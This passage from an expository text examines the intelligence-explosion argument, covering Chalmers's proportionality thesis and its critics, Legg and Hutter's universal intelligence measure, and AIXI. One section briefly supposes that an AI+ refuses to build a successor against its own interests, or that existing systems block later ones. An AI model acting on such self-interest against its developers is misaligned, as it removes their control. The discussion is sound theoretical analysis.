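Step 2 relies on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the other's best. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

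Chalmers's evidence is brief. He expects a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next gain could be much larger than 10%. He also says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. First, it comes from a single moment, the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Someone who doubts the thesis can accept that it held in Turing's time and still expect it to fail later. Second, the example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet could not have designed a computer. Thorstad also sees little reason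 to call the difference in design ability small, given what Turing achieved with it.

The second fault is more damaging. One way to repair the example is to consider only design ability instead of intelligence. But then the machine that Turing designed would have to be a better designer than he was, or at least a designer of some sort, and the first computers designed nothing. The example shows a good designer producing a useful machine, not another designer as the thesis requires.

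The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar objection, which *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes before replying to it. Walsh thought the idea of an explosion rests on confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A chess program that can beat every human player may be unable to write a line of code. The objection is less of a problem for Good's ultraintelligent machine, which is better than any human at everything, including design. But it does mean that a high score on a general intelligence test isn't enough, because the machine has to be better specifically at building its successor.

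Whether the thesis is true also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Ord gives the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. Each 10% gain in strength adds about 17 Elo points. A player who rises from 1500 to 2300 this way becomes a hundred times stronger, but each step raises the Elo rating by a smaller percentage, from about 1.1% at the start to 0.7% at the end. Gains that are proportionate on the strength scale are therefore less than proportionate on the Elo scale.

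Chalmers answers that we should use a scale close to our ordinary idea of intelligence, so that the conclusion still describes a machine we would all recognise as far more intelligent than us. This is reasonable, but our ordinary idea of intelligence isn't numerical. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than they are, but few could say whether it was by 10% or by a factor of three.

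### A version without intelligence

Some psychologists and philosophers deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers therefore gave a second version of the argument, which uses two narrower capacities. *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. *H* is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war.

Let G(a) be how much of *G* a system *a* has, and let G′(a) be the highest *G* of any system that *a* can create. Chalmers needs two ways in which one quantity can follow another:

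- *G* **strictly tracks** *H* if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10% more *G* always has at least 10% more *H*.
- *G* **loosely tracks** *H* if, for any level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees that a system exceeds it. *H* may lag a long way behind.

*G* is self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create a system with more *G* than we have and if *G* strictly tracks *G′* in the line of systems that starts with us.

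Suppose human programming ability is 100 and the best programmer we can build scores 110, so it has 10% more *G* than we do. By strict tracking, the best programmer this machine can build must be at least 10% better than the best we can build, so it scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133, and each later generation is at least 10% above the last. The argument still assumes the proportionality thesis, in the form of the requirement that *G* strictly tracks *G′*, but only for programming.

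*H* then rises too, even if it tracks *G* only loosely. If *H* goes up by one unit each time *G* grows tenfold, it rises slowly, but it can still reach any level if *G* keeps growing. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold rise in *H* takes a thousandfold rise in *G*. If *G* grows 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if *H* grew in proportion to *G*.

Chalmers also shows that the argument can work with weaker assumptions. *G* has to track *H* only within some class of systems, such as those with a particular architecture. It is also enough for *G* to track the ability to create systems with *H*, rather than *H* itself. For instance, better designers may be better at designing happy systems even if they aren't happier themselves. Instead of AI+, the process could start with a program much less intelligent overall than a person, if the program were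 good enough at improving itself, although Chalmers thought humans were the clearest example of a starting point.

### How far the induction reaches

Without any restriction, the argument implies that intelligence has no maximum. If every generation is at least 10% better than the last forever, intelligence eventually passes every finite level. Anyone who thinks a maximum exists must therefore think the proportionality thesis fails at or before that maximum.

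Chalmers saw that people might reasonably doubt the thesis "all the way to infinity", and restricted it. It has to hold only for enough generations to reach AI++. How many that is depends on the height of the target:

| Rise in intelligence | Generations at 10% each |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 |
| 10 times | 25 |
| 100 times | 49 |
| 1,000 times | 73 |
| 1 million times | 145 |
| 1 trillion times | 290 |

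If AI++ is at 100 times the human level and the ceiling is at a trillion times, the argument requires 49 generations and doesn't cover the other 241 needed to reach the ceiling. The process could stop at generation 50, and every premise of the restricted argument would still be true. So Chalmers can establish AI++, if the thesis holds that far, without giving any reason to think that machines would come near a ceiling.

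To show that the process gets close to the maximum, he would need to add the premise that wherever a system 10% more intelligent than the best existing one is possible, the best existing one can design it and does. The process could then stop only when no 10% improvement is possible, so it would reach at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the maximum. This premise is much stronger than the restricted thesis, since it has to hold at levels of intelligence about which nobody knows anything.

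The gains don't have to stay at 10% for the argument to work. Ord shows that they can shrink with each generation and still add up without limit, as long as they don't shrink too fast. If human intelligence is 1 and the gains are 0.1, then 0.1/2, then 0.1/3 and so on, intelligence eventually passes every level. But reaching 100 this way would take a 430-digit number of generations, so in practice the machines would be stuck. They must also be able to make some gain at every level, because they would plateau at the first level where they couldn't find an improvement.

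Ord lists several points at which an intelligence explosion could stop early. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power. The machines may lack data on skills that people never write down. Or the first AI may have some limitation of its own that stops the explosion before it reaches any of these limits. Ord notes that people sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If it can stop earlier, two explosions that start from different machines might end at different levels.

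*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a simple model of an explosion that runs out. It compares *g*, which is how much each gain in capability speeds up research, with σ, which is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Progress accelerates while *g* is larger than σ. If *x* is the current capability and *X* is the most that the current approach can reach, then

σ = β/(X − x),

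where β sets how steeply the difficulty rises. For example, let *X* be 10, β be 2 and *g* stay at 1. At the start σ is only 0.2, so progress accelerates. At *x* = 8 it equals 1, and from there on the work gets harder faster than the machines get better at it. Here *X* is the limit of one approach to AI, and a scientific advance could raise it, so reaching *X* is compatible with a ceiling much higher up.

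The same caution applies to evidence from real systems. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, gains in a system's ability to improve itself over a few generations do not imply that the acceleration will continue. Eight generations of 10% gains would still be impressive, because they would roughly double intelligence.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent criticism by philosophers, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities enough in a short time to affect safety. This smaller change relies much less on the proportionality thesis than reaching AI++ does.

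### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the ways the explosion might fail into three classes. *Structural obstacles* mean no capacity amplifies itself for long enough. *Correlation obstacles* mean a capacity does amplify itself, but the capacities we care about don't rise with it. *Manifestation obstacles* mean systems could create better successors but don't.

Chalmers considers three structural obstacles. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, which he thinks would be a surprising coincidence. Higher levels might exist but be unreachable from ours. Or returns might diminish. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it began. He regards this as perhaps the most serious obstacle. He also worries about local maxima, where no small change helps, but expects designers to be able to get past some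 of them with larger changes.

Chalmers has a fallback if the structural obstacles turn out to be real. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Speed and numbers alone could produce such a being, with no individual mind above the level of a genius, and he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. The team would have to run about 160 million times as fast as the original. He also treats speed here as something close to intelligence, which he had declined to do in 2010.

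Correlation obstacles have become more topical since Chalmers wrote about them. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies once set out to build general intelligence and now concentrate on coding and AI research. People usually expect superintelligence in every field to follow soon after machines take over AI research. In Chalmers's terms, the companies are trying to raise *G* and expect *H* to rise with it. Ord gives a reason why *H* might not follow. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. In fields where nobody can write such a check, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. Chalmers's own answer to correlation obstacles is that a machine too narrow to have *H* might still be good at building machines that have it.

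Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious class. Some are *situational*, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. He admits in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a missing ability is blurry here. If a machine knows how to build its successor but would need more electricity than the planet produces, the successor won't be built. One could call the shortage a defeater, in which case the argument survives, or say that the machine can't build its successor, in which case step 2 is false.

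Other obstacles are *motivational*, and Chalmers thought these were the most likely to stop an explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the military would not try to prevent it, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. An AI+ might also be intelligent enough to realise that a more intelligent successor is not in its interests, and refuse to build one. The first AI+ could overcome these obstacles if it badly wants a successor, but AI+ systems that already exist may be able to stop a later one.

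### Superteachers

Twenty-six commentaries on Chalmers's paper appeared in the same journal. Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, only three of whom dealt with the argument in detail. In his reply, he expressed "mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument's success might depend largely on it.

The same reply contains a good test of the thesis, from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. In this test, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion that made present-day education look feeble.

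The parody copies Good's argument almost word for word, but it must be flawed, because teachers have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without any explosion. Chalmers suggests two possible flaws. First, it is far from clear that we can train a superteacher, since no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce one. In the terms of his own argument, the parody's extension premise fails. Second, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Even if this worked for a while, the capacity of the human brain would probably bring diminishing returns eventually.

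Chalmers leaves it open whether AI design escapes these problems, though he notes that a defender of Good could argue that it does. The most obvious difference is that a teacher can't change a pupil's brain, while an AI can design a successor with more memory, faster hardware or a different way of learning. The AI can also copy everything it knows into its successor exactly, while a teacher has to explain it again to every new class. If the brain's fixed capacity is what stops the teaching explosion, the ability to design a successor with more capacity is a reason to expect AI to get further.

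This reason applies only to machines that can change whatever is holding them back. Ord describes an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, while the model itself stays the same. He expects the agent to improve somewhat at first and then very little. The agent is in much the same position as the teacher, because it can change how the model works but not what the model can learn.

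## A mathematical maximum: the AIXI agent

Chalmers argues in terms of 10% gains in intelligence without an exact way to measure them, and without a measure it is hard to say what maximum intelligence would be. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a score that applies to any agent, whether a fly, a person or a program. The score has a highest possible value, and Hutter had earlier described the agent that achieves it.

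### The measure

Legg and Hutter reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of this phrase a mathematical definition.

An *agent* is anything that chooses its next action based on what it has seen so far. An *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two fair 50-cent coins, and the agent keeps the dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. Always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. Rewards take the place of goals because many agents can't understand instructions, which is also why people train dogs with food.

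An agent's *value* in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents collects more can depend on when the rewards are totalled. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose one deadline for every task, so they consider only environments whose total reward over all time never exceeds 1. The rules of each environment then determine how much an agent gains by being quick.

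The "wide range" is every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, in line with Occam's razor. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits these four numbers just as well and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as the correct answer, so they already reward a preference for simple explanations.

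To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. For a typical random string of that length, no program is much shorter than the string itself. If K(μ) is the complexity of an environment μ, its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The score of an agent π is then

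Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the agent's value in μ. The weights add up to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Program lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

### Three environments and two agents

Nobody can work out the full sum, but a miniature version shows how it behaves. Two of the environments here are adapted from Legg and Hutter:

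- **Buttons.** There are two buttons. In cycle *k* the agent earns 2^(−k) if it presses a different button from last time, and otherwise nothing. The first press earns nothing.
- **Slide.** At the bottom of a playground slide, the agent can rest, which pays 2^(−k)/16, or climb, which pays nothing. After a climb it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and this pays 2^(−k).
- **Chess.** The agent plays one game against a fixed opponent and earns 1 for a win.

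The complexities in the table are invented, and a real description of chess would need far more than 12 bits. One agent is a chess program that always wins but repeats the same action forever in every other environment. The other is a simple learner that takes a cycle or two to find the pattern in the first two environments but loses at chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for chess program | Value for learner |
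|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slide | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.0625 | 0.198 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The learner gets 0.25 for the buttons because it presses the same one twice before it starts to alternate, and so collects 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The scores are

chess program: 0/16 + 0.0625/64 + 1/4,096 ≈ 0.0012

learner: 0.25/16 + 0.198/64 + 0/4,096 ≈ 0.0187.

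The learner scores about fifteen times as high, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

This small world also has a maximum score, which no agent can exceed however fast its hardware. An agent that alternated buttons from the start, climbed the slide at once and won at chess would reach it, scoring 0.5/16 + 0.333/64 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0367.

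### How AIXI chooses

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It has the highest possible score over all computable environments, and it starts without knowing which of them it is in. In each cycle it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that disagree with what it has seen.
2. It gives each remaining program *q*, of length ℓ(q), the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)).
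3. It works through every possible future up to the end of its life. Where the environment would respond, it averages over the possible responses, using the weights. Where it would have to act again, it assumes that it will take the best action, given what it would know by then.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, waits for the response, and starts again.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits all of this into one line, which in slightly simplified form is

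action in cycle *k* = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each "max" represents a choice by the agent, and each Σ before the bracket represents an average over responses. The bracket contains the rewards from now until the last cycle *m*. The final Σ adds up the weights of the programs that fit both the past and the imagined future.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this kind of reasoning with a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. Legg and Hutter call yes the most intelligent answer in that round, though clearly not the most successful one. AIXI would probably say yes as well. If the exception for the thirteenth note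 adds 20 bits to the program, AIXI gives that longer program about a millionth of the weight it gives the simple rule. It would then refuse the note only if being shot would lower its reward by about a million times the value of the note.

AIXI therefore doesn't get the highest possible reward in every environment, and no agent could. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proves this with two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and action 1 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of them. A second example works like a safe whose code could be any of a million equally complicated ones. The only way to find the right code is to try them in some order, and in any order the right one could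 come last, so even the most intelligent possible agent could fail 999,999 times.

AIXI has the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence by construction. The measure averages rewards over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that same average. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI would therefore rank first even if the measure were a poor account of intelligence.

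The case for the measure has to rest on other grounds. Legg and Hutter point out that it ranks simple agents sensibly, and that Hutter had proved that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible wherever a general agent can. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this result fails for some choices of weights, such as those that lead AIXI to expect zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed routine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Without that justification, any fixed set of weights would still have a maximum, but it would be harder to say why AIXI's set is the right one.

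### Why no computer can run it

The first difficulty is that AIXI has to know what every program would do. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. A computer that tried to carry out step 1 would have to wait for outputs that may never come. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason. Someone who has found a 500-bit program for a string can't be sure that it is the shortest, because a 400-bit program that is still running might eventually print the same string.

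Even without this problem, step 3 would be infeasible, because with only two possible actions and two possible responses in each cycle, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible futures for the next hundred cycles.

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI was at least *limit-computable*, meaning that a computer could give a provisional answer, keep revising it, and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody would know when it had settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. As the computer refines its estimates, the action that looks slightly better may keep changing, and the computer can never establish that the two are equal. Second, when AIXI has no fixed lifetime, Hutter's original definition counts only futures in which the interaction never ends.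 Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by rewriting the definition of expected reward and accepting any action whose expected reward is within some small amount ε of the best. This nearly optimal version is limit-computable.

A machine with unlimited time could approach AIXI's behaviour, but nobody could tell from its provisional answers how close it was. The universal intelligence measure has the same difficulty. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a usable test, which they described as "not straightforward".

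Some versions of AIXI could run on real computers in principle. Hutter's AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per cycle, but it needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the factor 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹, so AIXI*tl* uses vastly more time than the agents it is guaranteed to match. A much rougher approximation, published in 2011, ran on ordinary computers and learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

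Other designs may also get close to optimal behaviour. AIXI plans with explicit models of its environment, as did every other agent of this kind until 2026. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that instead directly predicts how much reward each action will lead to, and proves that this agent eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, provided that it gives some weight to the true hypothesis.

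### Does a maximum rule out an explosion?

In 2012, Hutter raised the possibility that a maximum level of intelligence would prevent an intelligence explosion, and he used two games to examine it.

In a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, perfect play is the upper bound on intelligence, and simple programs can learn it by playing against themselves. If these programs then run on computers a million times faster, they play the same perfect games in less time. A speed explosion is possible in this world, but an intelligence explosion is not, because the programs reach the bound almost at once.

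Chess also has an upper bound, set by a perfect player that follows every line of play to the end of the game, assuming the best moves by both sides. This would take far more computing than anyone has. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player, and one can always design a game for which there isn't enough. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without reaching the bound. Hutter doubted that this would amount to an explosion, because the programs improve by searching faster, which he did not count as intelligence, and their scores cannot rise past the bound. He didn't think rescaling the scores to put the bound at infinity would make the players' real progress any more explosive.

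The full measure resembles chess in this respect. Nobody can build AIXI, and no machine can reach its score, but machines can get closer and closer to it. If nothing limits their size, a better machine is always possible, so there is no most intelligent one, just as there is no largest number below 1. There could be a best machine only if physical or practical limits ruled out better ones.

Whether there is room for an intelligence explosion below AIXI's score depends on how high humans score. If AIXI scored 0.5 and a typical human 0.001, a machine could in principle score up to 500 times as high as we do. If the human score were 0.1, no machine could reach even five times our score, and Chalmers's AI++, read as a hundred times the human level, would be impossible on this scale. Nobody has measured the human score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether it might be unimpressive even compared with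 some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input.

Hutter was also unsure how much the last small gains would matter. An improvement from 0.498 to 0.499 seems too small to matter, but he suggested that in a society of agents close to AIXI, beating a rival by a tiny amount might make "all the difference" for survival or power. He compared this to sports decided by a split second, but admitted that the analogy was weak.

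The weights provide a better reason to take this worry seriously. In the miniature example, the chess program beats the learner at chess every time, yet this adds only 1/4,096 to its score. If the environment took 1,000 bits to describe, mastering it would add at most 2^(−1,000). The environment in which real machines compete might well be that complex. Two agents could then have almost identical scores even if one always wins in the only environment that matters in practice. A small gap in score therefore neither implies nor rules out such an advantage.

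### A society of AIXIs

To explore where an intelligence explosion might lead, Hutter imagined a virtual world full of competing software agents. He thought an explosion implausible if their computing power stayed fixed, even if they found better algorithms. If their computing power grew, the result would depend on how they used it. If they sped up themselves and their surroundings equally, they wouldn't notice any change. They could instead run more agents, each as limited as before, although the society as a whole might become more intelligent. Or they could give each agent more computing power.

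In the last case, Hutter expected competition to make individuals more intelligent. Agents that want computing power and use it well would multiply, and the rest would disappear. Since AIXI is the most intelligent agent by his measure, he concluded that the population should converge on a "society of AIXIs", whose members would all aim to be AIXI and fall short only for lack of computing power. Like Omohundro, he thought these agents would probably improve themselves.

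This is an argument for the third part of the fuller claim, that the process would come near the ceiling, and it doesn't rely on the proportionality thesis. One weakness is that natural selection favours whatever survives, intelligent or not, and Hutter mentions that bacteria do very well without intelligence. Another is that he assumes the agents are free to compete, but a single ruler, human or artificial, could stop the process at any point.

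Limited computing power is a further problem, because an agent that tries to be good at everything has to spread its resources over many tasks, while a specialist can spend all of them on one. In the miniature example, the learner has fifteen times the chess program's score but would lose to it in a competition decided by chess. Hutter expected designed intelligences to fill economic niches, which suggests that the society might include many specialists that are nothing like AIXI.

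The theory of AIXI doesn't strictly cover such a society either, because it assumes that the agent's environment is computable, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their own environment and share it with others like them. Real machines would be computable and so avoid this problem, but an agent that has to predict rivals as powerful as itself would still find it hard to simulate them all.

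Even if Hutter was right that agents would move towards AIXI, "limited only by computing power", they could remain very far below its score. Each small step towards that score might take a thousand times more computing than the last.

### The endpoint of a continuum

Hutter and Legg returned to the subject in June 2026, as two of the fourteen authors of a long Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. In it, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat intelligence as a continuum, with the universal intelligence measure as its scale, and place three kinds of system on it:

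- *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median human.
- *ASI*, or artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field.
- *Universal AI*, which they identify with AIXI, is the endpoint. More and more powerful ASIs can approach it from below but never reach it.

The report describes an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and that needs at most about a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it to solve the problem.

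Genewein and colleagues don't calculate a score for any of the three, and they say that their use of the measure is "not literal". The order therefore rests on a qualitative judgement. An ASI is much better than a human at nearly everything people do, so it should score higher on a measure that rewards general ability, and AIXI has the highest score by definition. They also don't estimate how far apart the three are, so an ASI might be halfway to AIXI or only a tiny part of the way there.

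According to the report, AIXI should not be compared directly with a language model that has already read much of the internet, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world. A fair comparison would use the model's training method instead, or give AIXI the same training data first. Even then, the language model might do better on a particular set of tests, because it is more specialised. AIXI is guaranteed to do better only when the range of tasks is broad enough, so the guarantee is of limited interest to someone who cares about a few hundred useful tasks. One could restrict the measure to tasks of human interest, but the report warns that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

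The theory gives Genewein and colleagues some reason to think that present methods could go far. AIXI combines an ideal predictor with planning. Developers train language models to predict text, which can be seen as a rough approximation of the first part, and then add search and planning, which correspond to the second. The researchers find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching ASI this way, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to achieve steady gains. They say diminishing returns or hard limits on computing might determine how far machines get, but they think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, November 2026) again starts from the continuum and describes the stage beyond AGI as increasingly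 a subject for empirical research.

The report also argues that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Physics limits how fast signals can travel and how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Some experiments have to run in real time, because nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough. If a treatment is meant to prevent a disease for ten years, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a doctor may still have to wait ten years to see whether it worked. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make.

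Other limits concern what a machine can know or work out. Its measurements have finite precision, so it can't predict or control everything. Some problems take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, although good approximate solutions often take much less. And some questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, have no general method of solution. The limits on computing don't apply to AIXI, because it is only a mathematical object, but it doesn't know its environment in advance, so it could still choose hell on its first move.

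Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits do little to help predict whether a superintelligence could do specific things, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. None of the listed limits clearly rules out either one, but the theory of AIXI doesn't show that a machine people could actually build would be able to do them.

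## Whether intelligence has one scale with a top

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Under other formulas, the best score for the same kind of agents is infinite or does not exist. Changing one technical setting in Legg and Hutter's formula can also drop AIXI from first place to nearly last. Some critics deny that a single number can measure intelligence.

### Stretching the scale

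Hutter used a chess program to show how easily a finite maximum becomes infinite. Suppose perfect play scores 1, and a program's score *I* rises steadily from 0 until it reaches 1 after a year. There is nothing explosive about this. Now replace every score with 1/(1 − I), which keeps all players in the same order:

| Time | *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90% of the year | 0.9 | 10 |
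| 99% of the year | 0.99 | 100 |
| 99.9% of the year | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| One year | 1 | infinite |

On the new scale, the program passes every finite level within the year. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 seems tiny wherever it occurs, and a perfect player seems a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more so. It's hard to see how anyone could prove this judgement about which scale is more natural.

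A logarithmic scale can do the opposite and make an explosion disappear, as Chalmers conceded. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human 100 and a machine 1,000. The machine is 900 points above the human, who is only 99 points above the mouse, so the machine counts as AI++. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the scores are 0, 2 and 3. The machine is then one point above the human, who is two points above the mouse, so it doesn't count as AI++.

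Only the order of the agents is sure to stay the same under such changes of scale. The existence of a ceiling is unaffected, because it depends only on whether some agent, real or imaginary, ranks at least as high as every other. But the claims that the ceiling is far above humans and that machines would come near it are about distances, which can change with the scale. On the 1/(1 − I) scale, for example, every imperfect chess player is infinitely far from perfect play.

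One can still describe a distance without points, for example by how often one player beats another. Genewein and colleagues do something similar when they define an ASI as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts. They also considered a stricter definition, under which an ASI is a system that does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. But nobody can list what the best possible agent could do that humans can't, so it is much harder to describe the distance from humans to the ceiling this way.

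Ord looked for facts about growth that stay true when the scale changes. Exponential growth isn't one of them, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing score grows only linearly. But if a score goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. Ord calls two measures *similar* if whenever one grows without bound, the other does as well. In that case, either both show a singularity or neither does. *I* and 1/(1 − I) are not similar, which is why they give different results for the chess program.

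Ord thinks some measures of AI could produce infinities that come only from the choice of measure, like *coordinate singularities* in physics. A system that fails at one task in ten averages ten tasks between failures, and one that fails at one in a thousand averages a thousand. If the second system stops failing altogether, its average becomes infinite, though its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. It took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, which disappears in other coordinates, while the infinity at the centre of the black hole does not.

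The same caution applies to a popular measure of progress, the time horizon used by the AI evaluator METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a certain reliability, measured by how long they take people. According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computation. Similarly, test scores that level off at 100% may have reached the limit of the test rather than the limit of intelligence.

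### A different reference machine

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the choice of reference machine. This choice usually matters little, because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator, so the lengths differ by at most the translator's length. An agent that only predicts a sequence will make a limited number of extra mistakes before it learns from the data. But an agent that also acts may never see the data it needs to correct its mistakes.

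In the miniature world with the buttons, the slide and the chess game, the learner scored about fifteen times as high as the chess program. Suppose we switch to a reference machine with the rules of chess built in, so that the chess environment needs only a very short program and the other two need longer ones:

| Environment | Bits on old machine | Bits on new machine | Value for chess program | Value for learner |
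|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slide | 6 | 12 | 0.0625 | 0.198 |
| Chess | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neither agent has changed, but the chess program now scores about 0.25 and the learner about 0.0003, a ratio of about 850 to 1.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) had already shown that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the bias can be extreme, even for AIXI.

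Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any fixed routine that a computer could follow. In a game where the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, for example, this could be a poor routine that gets only every third bit right. They then choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a trapped world, which behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses this machine might begin with 99% of its belief in the trapped world and 1% in everything else. While it follows the routine, its observations fit both equally well, so these odds never change. It expects an average reward of about 0.33 if it stays with the routine and at most 0.01 if it leaves, so it stays and gets a third of the bits right, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

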